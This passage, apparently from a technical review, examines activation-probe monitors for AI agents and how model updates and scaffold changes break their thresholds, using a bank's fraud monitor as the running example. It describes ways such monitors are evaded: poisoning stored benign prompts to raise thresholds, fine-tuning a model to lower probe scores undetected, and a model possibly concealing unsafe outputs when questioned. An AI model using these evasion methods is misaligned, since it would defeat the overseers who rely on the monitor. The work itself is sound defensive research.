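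Monitoring activations didn't improve on monitoring text here. A text-based monitor caught two cases at the 5% setting and 22 at the 10% setting, compared with two and 20 for the last-token monitor. At the 5% setting, all the detections came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. The text monitor's two false alarms also came from Slack, so its false-alarm rate was 14.3% there and 2.7% overall. A single threshold can therefore concentrate false alarms in one environment.

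The results also depend heavily on the alarm unit. When Gao used one attempt per case instead of ten, the combined text-and-activation monitor caught between 0% and 96% of unsafe cases at the 10% false-alarm setting, depending on which random seed supplied the attempt. Six of the ten seeds had too few benign cases to set a 5% false-alarm threshold. Much of the range is probably due to the small samples, but it still makes any single detection rate weak evidence here.

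These results don't establish that activation monitors usually fail on agents. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test covered one type of attack. That test also had only 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18.7% false-alarm rate is 10.6% to 29.3%. Treating ten attempts as one unit makes sense for an agent that may retry a task, but not for an agent that makes each payment once or for a monitor that stops the agent at the first alarm.

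### Checking false alarms on trusted prompts

Measuring detection requires labelled attacks, which are hard to collect. Benign prompts are easier to store, and Shire and Kim tested whether these prompts can reveal that a threshold no longer works after a model update. They counted a monitor as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, 11 of the 18 main comparisons met this definition. In ten of them, both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate rose. The more worrying exception was the replacement of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 with v0.2, where false alarms fell by nearly 95% and detection fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973, and an operator would have noticed only that the monitor raised fewer alerts.

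Shire and Kim's check runs the stored benign prompts through the old and new models and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. It then uses bell curves to estimate how much the false-alarm rate has changed at the threshold T:

ratio = P(Z > (T − μ_new)/σ_new) / P(Z > (T − μ_old)/σ_old)

Here Z is a standard normal random variable. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and T is 2.33, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the new scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the estimated false-alarm rate is 6.4%. The ratio is above 2, so the check flags the update.

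The table compares this check with three alternatives, across 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer.

| Check | Damaged monitors flagged | Undamaged monitors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-alarm rate on benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of alarms on the same prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Any change in the distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

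The AUROC check flags a monitor if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. A stricter cut-off might not help much, because the correlation between the fall in AUROC and the damage was only 0.37, with a confidence interval that included zero. The last check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, responds to any change in the benign scores, even among scores far below the threshold, so it flagged almost half of the undamaged monitors.

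Counting alarms works about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. But the 156 combinations come from only seven model updates, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if the combinations were independent.

CKA, the similarity measure that Usama and Chang applied to system prompts, was also a poor predictor of false alarms. CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-alarm rate more than tripled.

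Once a check finds a problem, the stored prompts can also supply a new threshold. In the nine comparisons from the first part of the study, resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, so a 1% target gave between 0.98% and 1.02%. It didn't always restore detection: in the comparison with the largest rise in false alarms, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

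The stored prompts must come from a source that attackers can't write to. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 stored ones, the recalculated threshold was so high that the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ten prompts are enough to use up all the false alarms that a 1% target allows. An agent's logs are therefore a risky source of "benign" examples, since tool results and memories can contain an attacker's text.

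### Thresholds that don't carry over

Rebuilding a monitor can also shift its scores relative to an old threshold. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic such as bad medical advice makes it misbehave much more widely. They used contrasting system prompts to compute seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The monitor uses the model's movement along these directions during training to predict what share of the model's answers will be misaligned, and it raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

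A monitor rebuilt from GPT-4.1 paraphrases of all 70 system prompts had an AUROC of 0.984 instead of 0.989, but it missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%. Lowering the threshold to 5.1% cut the misses to 4.6%. A developer who retrains a probe for a new scaffold should likewise expect to need a new threshold, even if the new probe ranks cases as well as the old one.

Changing the training method had a larger effect. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on models trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, then applied it to models whose training changed every weight. AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

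Evidence from a change of dataset is less clear. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models using XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. When the probes were applied unchanged to eight models derived from them, AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. But a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts in the base models caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench.

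The threshold is only part of the reason, because AUROC was also lower on OR-Bench, at 0.67 to 0.84 compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. Overfitting may also have contributed. The probes' default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of the same toxic prompts, so the threshold from XSTest must have been well above zero, probably because the probes gave unusually high scores to prompts they had trained on. A developer should therefore set the threshold on examples the probe has not seen. The default threshold also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

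If a monitor gets worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, a new threshold can only partly reduce its errors. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five activation monitors that had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data. On closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and the old thresholds flagged at least 48 of the 70 harmless prompts. With new thresholds chosen from labelled matched pairs, the error rate was still 23% to 33%.

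### From new models to new scaffolds

None of these studies replaced an agent's scaffold. The closest cases are three of Shire and Kim's updates, which changed both the model's weights and the text around the user's prompt. The table shows the false-alarm rate after each update as a multiple of the rate before it.

| Update | Change in the text | Ordinary benign prompts | Alarming but harmless prompts |
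|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Default system text added | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Default system text changed | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to fine-tuned | Plain text replaced by a chat template | 5.9 | 10.4 |

We can't tell how much of this comes from the text and how much from the weights. The direction of the change also depended on how the monitor read the input. These results use activations averaged over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead used activations from the last token of the whole input, the Llama and Qwen updates cut false alarms on ordinary prompts by at least half, but that version also used newly selected layers.

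After the Qwen update, the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts hardly changed, but false alarms on alarming-sounding prompts more than doubled. The monitor would still have passed the benign-prompt check, so the bank's stored examples should include honest payments that look suspicious, such as a first transfer to a landlord's new account.

Alarm units and minimum sample sizes are calculated the same way for a new scaffold. For a 5% false-alarm budget and 95% confidence, the bank needs at least 59 honest tasks run in the new scaffold. It has to rerun whole tasks rather than just replay stored prompts, because the later steps of a task depend on what the agent does. It then has to compare false-alarm rates per task.

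Checking the false-alarm rate on benign prompts may be less informative about missed cases after a scaffold change. In Shire and Kim's main comparisons, whenever false alarms changed enough to count as damage, detection changed in the same direction. Tool specifications can instead bring harmful and benign scores closer together, and the resulting loss of detection may not show up in the false-alarm rate.

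Shire and Kim produced such a failure on purpose by fine-tuning a model to lower the monitor's scores on one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they targeted, detection fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five training runs, and neither the AUROC check nor the benign-prompt check flagged those runs. A further check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category flagged all three. They designed that check after seeing the attack results and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. The missing test matters less for accidental scaffold effects, which aren't designed to evade the check.

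## Making a monitor less dependent on its scaffold

If the bank's fraud monitor stops working under the new agent software, the bank can train a new probe, but it needs labelled fraud attempts run in the new scaffold, which are scarce. A better pooling rule helps with long inputs but not with the other changes. More varied training data isn't a dependable fix either, since training on opposite-day examples didn't stop Gemma's factuality probe from flipping in other conversations.

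Researchers have tried several other ways to keep a probe useful for longer. Most of their tests changed the model or the dataset rather than the scaffold, so we partly have to infer how well the methods would work for agents.

### Mapping new activations onto old ones

Suppose the bank runs the same thousand requests through both scaffolds and saves the activation at the end of each request. It doesn't need to know which requests are fraudulent. It then looks for a matrix A that turns each new activation h′ into something close to the old activation h for the same request, for example by making

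Σ ‖A h′ − h‖²

as small as possible over the thousand pairs. The frozen probe then scores A h′ instead of h′.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this kind of realignment on model updates. It used probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests a model should refuse. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced a frozen probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal had mostly survived but the old probes no longer matched it.

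Realignment recovered most of the lost performance without labels. Duan tried it on 216 combinations of monitor, model, update and probe, of which 111 needed repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 from an original AUROC of about 0.855, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the scores worse, so the method depends on matching each input with itself before and after the update.

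The repair rate is perfect partly because the criterion was lenient. A repair counted if it regained half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71. The recovery figures are also for the best label-free result in each case, and because they are AUROCs, they don't show whether the old thresholds work again.

A scaffold change may be harder to undo than these updates. For a linear probe,

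w·(A h′) = (Aᵀw)·h′

so the realigned probe is just another linear probe on the new activations. It can't rank cases better than the best linear probe that the bank could train there with labels. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a scaffold that rotates all activations by 90 degrees makes the probe useless, and a map that rotates them back repairs it completely. But if the scaffold moved the fraudulent requests from (2, 0) and (2, 1) to (0, 0) and (0, 1), where the honest ones already are, identical activations would need different scores. No realignment can restore a signal that the new context has removed.

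The tool experiments by Pan and colleagues fall between these extremes. In Llama-3.1-8B, even a direction recomputed with labels recovered only just over half of the AUROC lost on the agent's input. That would count as a repair under Duan's rule, but there is no reason to expect realignment to recover all of it.

Applying the method to scaffolds would also require some care with the data:

- Boilerplate may add a constant vector to every activation, which a matrix alone can't generally remove. The map should therefore include an offset, A h′ + c.
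- The pairs should include some harmful requests, even if nobody labels them, because JSON specifications moved harmful and benign requests differently.
- Once an agent acts differently in the two scaffolds, the later steps no longer match. The bank would have to replay one recorded run in both formats.

After fitting the map, the bank can compute Aᵀw once and use it as the new probe, so realignment adds almost no computation to monitoring.

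### Distances to fixed examples

Realignment requires a new map for every scaffold. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead trained probes on a description of the activations that should change less in the first place. They chose several hundred example inputs, called *anchors*, and described each activation h by its angle to the activation aᵢ of each anchor:

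rᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖))

With 300 anchors, the probe's input is a list of 300 angles. In the main version, h and aᵢ each contain the activations from all the model's layers, joined end to end, so nobody has to choose a layer. Rotating every activation in the same way leaves the angles unchanged, as long as the anchors also go through the new scaffold, but adding a constant vector to every activation changes them.

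Bakker and Louizos mainly wanted to move probes from one model to another, but they also tested probes on new data within the same model. One probe read the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a maths problem and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They trained it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe.

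Anchors produced no such gain on safety data. When probes were moved between two collections of user prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, the average AUROC was 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without. Poor anchor coverage may be part of the problem, since test examples lay further from the nearest anchor in the transfer direction with the larger loss. But mixing anchors from the two collections did not improve average performance in a test that changed both the model and the dataset.

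The test closest to a scaffold change removed a two-sentence system prompt from trivia questions. The probes had to predict which answer was correct. Anchored probes lost less performance than ordinary ones, but the drop was still large. Their AUROC fell by 8.1 points on average, compared with 11.1 for ordinary probes. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, their detection rate fell by about 14 points, compared with 23.7 for ordinary probes.

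After the prompt change, the average AUROC of anchored probes trained on a different model fell only slightly, from 0.896 to roughly 0.885. The average for anchored probes trained on the same model fell from 0.937 to roughly 0.856, so they did worse than the probes trained on a different model. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that same-model probes rely on cues specific to one model and one style of prompt. If so, a developer could use several models to find and discard fragile probes, even when only one of those models will be monitored. The evidence comes from a single kind of prompt change on trivia questions.

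In one test by Bakker and Louizos, most of the improvement came from the anchors rather than from combining layers, though it isn't clear how much each contributes in general. They trained probes on one trivia dataset, TruthfulQA, and tested them on another, SciQ. The AUROC was 0.749 for an ordinary single-layer probe, 0.853 for a single-layer anchored probe and 0.880 for an anchored probe on all layers.

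After one of the LoRA updates to Qwen2.5-7B, however, single-layer anchored probes lost more than ordinary single-layer probes did (13.0 points versus 8.1). An anchored probe that combined six layers lost only 0.3 points, but an ordinary probe on the same six layers might have lost just as little.

A deployer would also have to test whether to recompute the anchors in the new scaffold. After model updates, recomputing them usually helped single-layer probes but made several multi-layer results worse. The extra computation is modest either way. For Llama-3.1-8B, comparing one token with 300 anchors across 32 layers takes about 39 million multiplications, roughly 0.5% of what the model needs to process the token.

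### Keeping only a few directions

Another approach is to discard most of the activation before training the probe. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) kept only three directions, which they derived from characters that the model played.

For deception, Llama-3.2-3B played eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about what information to disclose. Averaging the layer-14 activations over a character's answers gave one vector per character. *Principal component analysis* then found the three directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃, along which these vectors varied most, and the probe used only the numbers u₁·h, u₂·h and u₃·h.

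The result is still a linear probe, with weights

w = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃

so it costs no more to run than any other. But training can choose only the three numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃, which leaves much less room to pick up accidental features of the training data. Any part of a scaffold's effect that is perpendicular to all three directions has no effect on the score.

Mahadik and Skapars tested the method on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the persona coordinates improved AUROC for most pairs, especially those where the ordinary probe had done badly. Some probes got worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, which is to be expected because the method keeps so little of the activation. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. Even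 with 40, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single pair.

This method's choice of directions may be a problem for agents. A scaffold usually gives the model a role, and both role descriptions and long agent sessions can move a model away from its default persona. A new role description might therefore shift activations along the directions this method keeps. The probe could become less sensitive to JSON formatting but more sensitive to the sentence telling the model it is a payments assistant. The bank could check this by running honest requests with several role descriptions and comparing the three coordinates.

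The method is also better suited to detecting a dishonest agent than to the bank's case, because the persona axes describe the character the model is playing. In the bank's case, the dishonest party is a customer or the sender of an email, and the agent may be playing an honest assistant throughout.

### Asking a question before reading the activations

A developer can change the text that the model processes just before the probe is applied, rather than the probe itself. In *prompted probing*, the monitor follows the passage with a fixed question, such as whether it contains violence, and scores the activation just before the model answers.

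Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested prompted probes on a version of GPT-4o, now an old model. These probes needed fewer labelled examples than the other probes tested. With enough examples, they were also better than the model's own yes-or-no answers, especially at detecting false answers to factual questions.

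They also tested harassment and violence probes when the data changed from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In all four tests, prompted probes performed at least as well on the new data as ordinary last-token probes that had performed similarly on the original data.

GuardQA, a later variant by Bakker and Louizos, shows a model its own reply and asks whether the reply is safe. The models' answers agreed with a separate safety classifier only 73% of the time on BeaverTails and 72% on Toxic-chat, while probes at the same position had AUROCs of 0.952 and 0.891. Accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the activations contain information missing from the answers.

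The question may not have helped much. In a similar test with longer replies, ordinary probes that read the replies with no question reached 0.965 and 0.886. Bakker and Louizos introduced GuardQA after weak early results, which they later attributed mainly to replies that were cut short.

The bank could use the method in two ways when the scaffold changes. One is to add the question to a copy of the agent's full input, so that the agent never receives it. The model can reuse the keys and values it has already computed, so it only has to process a few dozen extra tokens. The probe then always scores the same final words, whatever the scaffold puts at the end of the agent's input, but all of the scaffold's text still comes before them and can affect the activations.

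Alternatively, the bank could copy only the customer's request and the latest tool results into a fixed template. This would remove more than Tillman and Mossing's template, which turned conversations into plain text but kept their content. The activations would no longer depend on the scaffold's role description or tool specifications, but the model would have to process the copied text again.

A monitor that checks several categories processes far fewer tokens if its template puts the question after the text. With ten categories, a 20,000-token text and 30-token questions, putting the question first means processing about 200,000 tokens, because each question changes the activations on all the text after it. Putting the question last takes only 20,300, because all ten questions can share one pass over the text. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question last worked almost as well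 as asking it both before and after the text.

A monitoring question could also trigger the behaviour it is meant to expose. A model that had learned to protect its own unsafe outputs might do so when asked about safety. Tillman and Mossing raise this possibility but consider the strong results on false factual answers a sign that it isn't happening yet. Those results are weak evidence about today's more capable models, and covering up a wrong trivia answer is a poor stand-in for covering up sabotage. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it adds no text.

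### Judging the request without JSON

A separate pass can also repair damage caused by the format of the scaffold's text. SafeKeep, Pan and colleagues' safeguard, first gives the model the request, the agent's role and instructions, and a plain-text description of the tools, then asks whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If the model answers no, SafeKeep sends the request to the normal agent with its JSON specifications. If the model answers yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the model's reply with refusal text.

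SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests in AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models. The same separate pass with JSON specifications reached only 45.0%, so a little more than half of the gain came from the change of format. Results varied widely between models. Each table cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of benign requests handled correctly.

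| Model | No safeguard | Separate pass with JSON | Separate pass with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% / 99% | 6.2% / 100% | 72.2% / 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% / 98% | 36.9% / 97% | 73.3% / 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% / 100% | 70.5% / 86% | 79.5% / 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% / 94% | 66.4% / 57% | 57.4% / 87% |

Pan and colleagues report overall accuracy but not accuracy on benign requests. The benign figures can be calculated from it because half of the test requests are benign and a harmful request counts as correct only if the model refuses it. With JSON, GPT-5.4 mini became more suspicious in general rather than better at recognising harm. It refused more harmful requests than with plain text, but it also failed on 43% of benign requests, so its higher refusal rate only looks like an exception to the main result.

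Although SafeKeep raised overall accuracy, it also lowered the average share of benign requests handled correctly from 98% to 89%. AgentHarm's benign requests deliberately resemble its harmful ones, so the share should be higher for ordinary traffic. Still, a bank couldn't block anywhere near one honest payment in ten, so it could use a verdict like this only to send a payment for further checks.

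SafeKeep uses the model's answer, not its activations, so applying it to probes is an untested proposal. It has some support, because plain-text specifications restored most of the separation that the frozen chat direction had lost in Llama-3.1-8B. The bank could add prompted probing to the same pass by ending it with a fixed question and scoring the activation there. Unlike realignment, this could bring back a signal that JSON had removed, because the model computes new activations from a different input.

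The code that converts tool specifications to plain text would then become part of the monitor. If new agent software described its tools in a format the converter handled badly, the monitor could fail even if the probe and its template were unchanged.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in what they require when the scaffold changes and in which effects they could undo. The last column is partly inference, because none of these studies replaced one complete scaffold with another. With any of the remedies, a monitor can produce scores without new labels, but measuring how much harm it still detects requires them.

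| Remedy | Needed for a new scaffold | Extra computation | What it could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment | The same unlabelled inputs in both scaffolds | Almost none after fitting | Shifts in the scores and a signal that has changed direction |
| Anchors | Possibly a rerun of the anchors | About 0.5% per token in an 8-billion-parameter model | Part of the sensitivity to prompt wording |
| Persona coordinates | Nothing | None | Shifts unrelated to the model's persona |
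| Question after the agent's input | Nothing | A few dozen tokens per check | A changing final token |
| Separate plain-text pass | A working converter for the tool specifications | A second pass over the selected text | A signal weakened by JSON or other scaffold text |

Realignment is the easiest option to try first when the activations still contain the signal. If a probe trained in the new scaffold also does badly, realignment won't help, and the bank has to change what the model processes. For payment fraud, a separate pass is a reasonable choice because much of the evidence is in the request and the retrieved email, and both can go into the template.

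The second pass is a worse choice for a monitor that looks for reward hacking while an agent works because, like a replay through another model, it can't reveal a plan that the agent never wrote down. That monitor has to use the activations from the original run, which were computed with all the scaffold's text earlier in the context.

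## Re-validating a monitor after a scaffold change

Whether the bank tries a remedy or leaves the monitor alone, it has to test whether the monitor works under the new agent software before anyone relies on its alarms. Researchers have tested most of the steps involved, usually on model updates or on agents' behaviour, but no published study appears to have combined them to re-validate a monitor after a scaffold change.

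### Why the pass rate is not enough

Task success after a scaffold change doesn't establish that the monitor still works, though it is much easier to check. In comparisons of coding agents, two scaffolds can produce similar pass rates while giving the model very different text.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most differences were too small to distinguish from zero. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen 3.6 Plus). The agents took a similar number of turns in both, so the gap comes mainly from the amount of text per turn, though differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may contribute.

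A 40-fold gap is probably unusual. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost 3 to 4 times as much. No single scaffold had the best pass rate for every model.

The system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Yet when Liu and Han moved a model to another scaffold, it edited nearly the same files as when they reran it in the old one. After a move from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code, someone who reviews only the agent's actions might notice no difference, even though the probe would be scoring activations that follow about 20 times as much boilerplate. Neither study measured activations, so we don't know how much the probe's scores would change.

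A scaffold can also change a lot without anyone replacing it. Liu and Han cite a study of one scaffold in which token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases, with no significant gain in score.

### Changes that should trigger a test

Popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to a figure Liu and Han cite, so a deployer can't run a full test for each one. A quick first check is to send the same few requests through the old and new releases and compare the exact text that reaches the model. This is more reliable than watching version numbers, because a release may change only the user interface, and someone may edit a prompt without a new release.

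The comparison won't catch changes that appear only later in a run, such as a new rule for retries. The table lists the changes that need more than this check. The middle column is based on evidence in earlier sections, and the last column is an inference from it.

| Change | Possible effect on the monitor | Is replay enough? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or role description | All scores shift, or the signal turns | For a first estimate |
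| Tool list or tool format | Harmful and harmless scores move closer together | No, test harmful runs too |
| Chat template or message labels | The last token changes, and so does the apparent source of the text | For a first estimate |
| Memory policy | More varied text comes before the request | Only with realistic memories |
| Context compaction | Text that raised the score disappears | Yes, if the monitor scores both the full history and the summary |
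| Retry rule or step limit | Each task has more or fewer chances of a false alarm | No, run whole tasks |

Adding a tool should trigger re-validation even if the agent rarely calls it. Rodríguez and colleagues found that activations shifted when they added tools to the input, before they told the model to call one.

### What the EU's code requires

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, some of the same changes are reasons to reassess a model. The code is a voluntary way for model developers to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models.

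Measure 7.6 requires a developer that has signed the code to update its risk report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples of such reasons include material changes in the tools the model can use and in how other software integrates it. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The wording is unclear about whether a new scaffold around an unchanged model counts as a change to the model.

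Other provisions are more relevant to the problem with monitors. One of the code's recitals says that risk assessments should consider the software around a model because it can affect how well safety measures work. Under Measure 3.5, developers that deploy their own model in a larger system should monitor it as part of that system. Under Measure 7.2, developers should state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail. A developer that relies on an activation monitor could list a new tool format or chat template as one of those conditions.

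None of these provisions mentions activation monitors, sets a false-alarm rate for them or describes how to re-test them. They also apply only to developers of the most advanced models, a group the drafters expected to number 5 to 15. A bank that runs someone else's model in its own scaffold would have to set its own rules.

### The steps and their sources

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for re-approving an agent after its model, tools or users change. The first two steps below adapt that procedure to activation monitors, which the paper doesn't discuss. The third step draws on *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), which measured how often a probe's verdict changes when nothing important has changed. Several later steps follow Gao's procedure for testing alarms.

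| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the scaffold and the monitor's settings | Liu and colleagues for the scaffold; no direct source for the monitor |
| 2. Fix the pass marks | Liu and colleagues; Gao |
| 3. Measure the noise floor | Khatri; Liu and Han |
| 4. Replay recorded runs, adding one part of the scaffold at a time | Adapted from Pan and colleagues and Gong and colleagues |
| 5. Count false alarms on honest runs in the new scaffold | Gao; Shire and Kim, for model updates |
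| 6. Test harmful runs from the new scaffold | No direct source |
| 7. Compare with a text-only monitor | Gao |
| 8. Set a new threshold if necessary | Gao |
| 9. Run the monitor silently before acting on alarms | No direct source |

### Record the setup and fix the pass marks

Liu and colleagues call their record of an agent's setup a *scope fingerprint*. It covers the model and its provider, the decoding and routing settings, the scaffold and tool versions, the data, the acceptance criteria and the resource limits. If the deployer can't verify which model a provider is serving, they should note that in the record.

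For a monitor, the deployer should also record the layer, token positions, pooling rule and threshold, along with the chat template and the rules for memory, compaction and retries. Khatri recommends recording the numerical precision and batch size too, since both affect activations. Saving the full text that reaches the model for a few fixed requests is also useful, because it captures changes that nobody thought to list.

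The deployer then chooses the alarm unit, the false-alarm budget and the lowest acceptable detection rate before seeing any results. Otherwise, the deployer could easily lower the standard to fit the results, for example by accepting a 60% detection rate.

Liu and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: pass, fail, unknown and not run. In one of their tests, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. A monitor can't raise an alarm on steps that never happened, so counting interrupted runs as honest runs without an alarm would understate its false-alarm rate.

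### Measure the noise floor

Some of a monitor's verdicts change even when the scaffold doesn't. The software that serves a model groups requests into batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware rounds numbers. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and spam messages from the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed only the batch size or numerical precision.

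On identical prompts, 0.076% of verdicts changed. The rate was higher for text that the model generated, because a small rounding difference can make it choose a different word, and everything after that word may then differ. When probes scored the 20th generated token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different text, compared with 0.15% where the text appeared to match.

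Comparing accuracy would have hidden most of these changes. At the 20th token, 2.8% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points because newly correct and newly wrong verdicts nearly cancelled out. A deployer should therefore compare verdicts case by case.

The bank can measure its own noise floor by replaying the same recorded runs twice with nothing changed. At Khatri's rate for identical text, at most 20 × 0.076% = 1.5% of twenty-step runs would get a different verdict. If a new tool list changes 10% of verdicts, noise is an unlikely explanation. But Khatri used short texts without a chat template, and expects safety probes with low false-alarm rates to be more sensitive, so the bank shouldn't adopt the 0.076% without measuring its own rate.

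Live runs vary much more. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on 45 hard coding tasks, a median of 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. The same share switched when they changed the scaffold, and 26% switched when they changed the model. If the bank compares one batch of runs from the old scaffold with one from the new, it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the scaffold. It needs a second batch from the old scaffold as a control.

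### Replay runs one part at a time

For the replay step, the bank rewrites recorded runs in the new scaffold's format, leaving the customer's words, the tool results and the agent's actions unchanged. It starts with the plain text of each run and adds the role description, tool specifications, action format and memories one at a time. At each stage it records separate average scores for honest and fraudulent runs, the AUROC, and the share of verdicts that changed. This shows which part causes a problem and whether the two classes' scores shifted together or moved closer to each other.

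A part of the scaffold can also have an effect just by making the input longer. To test this, Gong and colleagues replaced the tool specifications with neutral text of the same length and kept the rest of the scaffold. Qwen3-8B then distinguished less sharply between requests to write code and requests to discuss it, so the content of the specifications mattered as well as their length. The bank could use the same control for its fraud scores.

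The order in which the bank adds the parts could also affect the result. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts on question answering. Adding up a separate effect for each part explained 92% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's average scores, but some parts helped in one combination and hurt in another. Adding a self-evaluation prompt to a tool-using agent also had opposite effects on two models, lowering the score from 0.284 to 0.212 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raising it from 0.369 to 0.441 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

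These are task scores, not activations, but a monitor's scores could depend on combinations in the same way. With five parts, the bank can test 12 versions of each run instead of all 32 combinations: the plain text, the full scaffold, the plain text with each part added alone, and the full scaffold with each part removed alone. If a part's effect when added differs from its effect when removed, that effect depends on the other parts.

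### Run the agent in the new scaffold

For the next two steps, the bank runs complete tasks in the new scaffold, including honest payments that look suspicious.

The harmful cases should also come from the new scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave, because the model and the agent differ in their inputs, possible actions, interactions with the world and internal processing. They describe their evidence as preliminary and don't expect the main argument to apply to methods that assess a model's internals. Their argument is therefore relevant to choosing test cases but not to predicting whether a probe will work.

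In their coding comparison, Vats and Golev classified 14 of 100 OpenHands-SDK runs as accepting a wrong solution as finished, but no Goose or OpenCode runs. A team that tested a monitor for false claims of success only on Goose runs would have had no positive cases of this kind, so it wouldn't know how the monitor handles them in OpenHands-SDK.

The bank can create positive cases by staging fraudulent emails in a test environment. Positive cases are harder to create for a monitor that looks for misconduct by the agent itself, since a well-behaved agent may produce very few. If there are too few to test the monitor, the right result of the re-validation is "unknown".

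### Compare with a text-only monitor

The text-only monitor should have the same information at the same moment as the activation monitor. If the activation monitor scores a payment before the agent makes it, the text monitor can't use the bank's response to the payment. The bank also has to set both monitors' thresholds on runs from the new scaffold, because a text monitor may stop working under that scaffold too.

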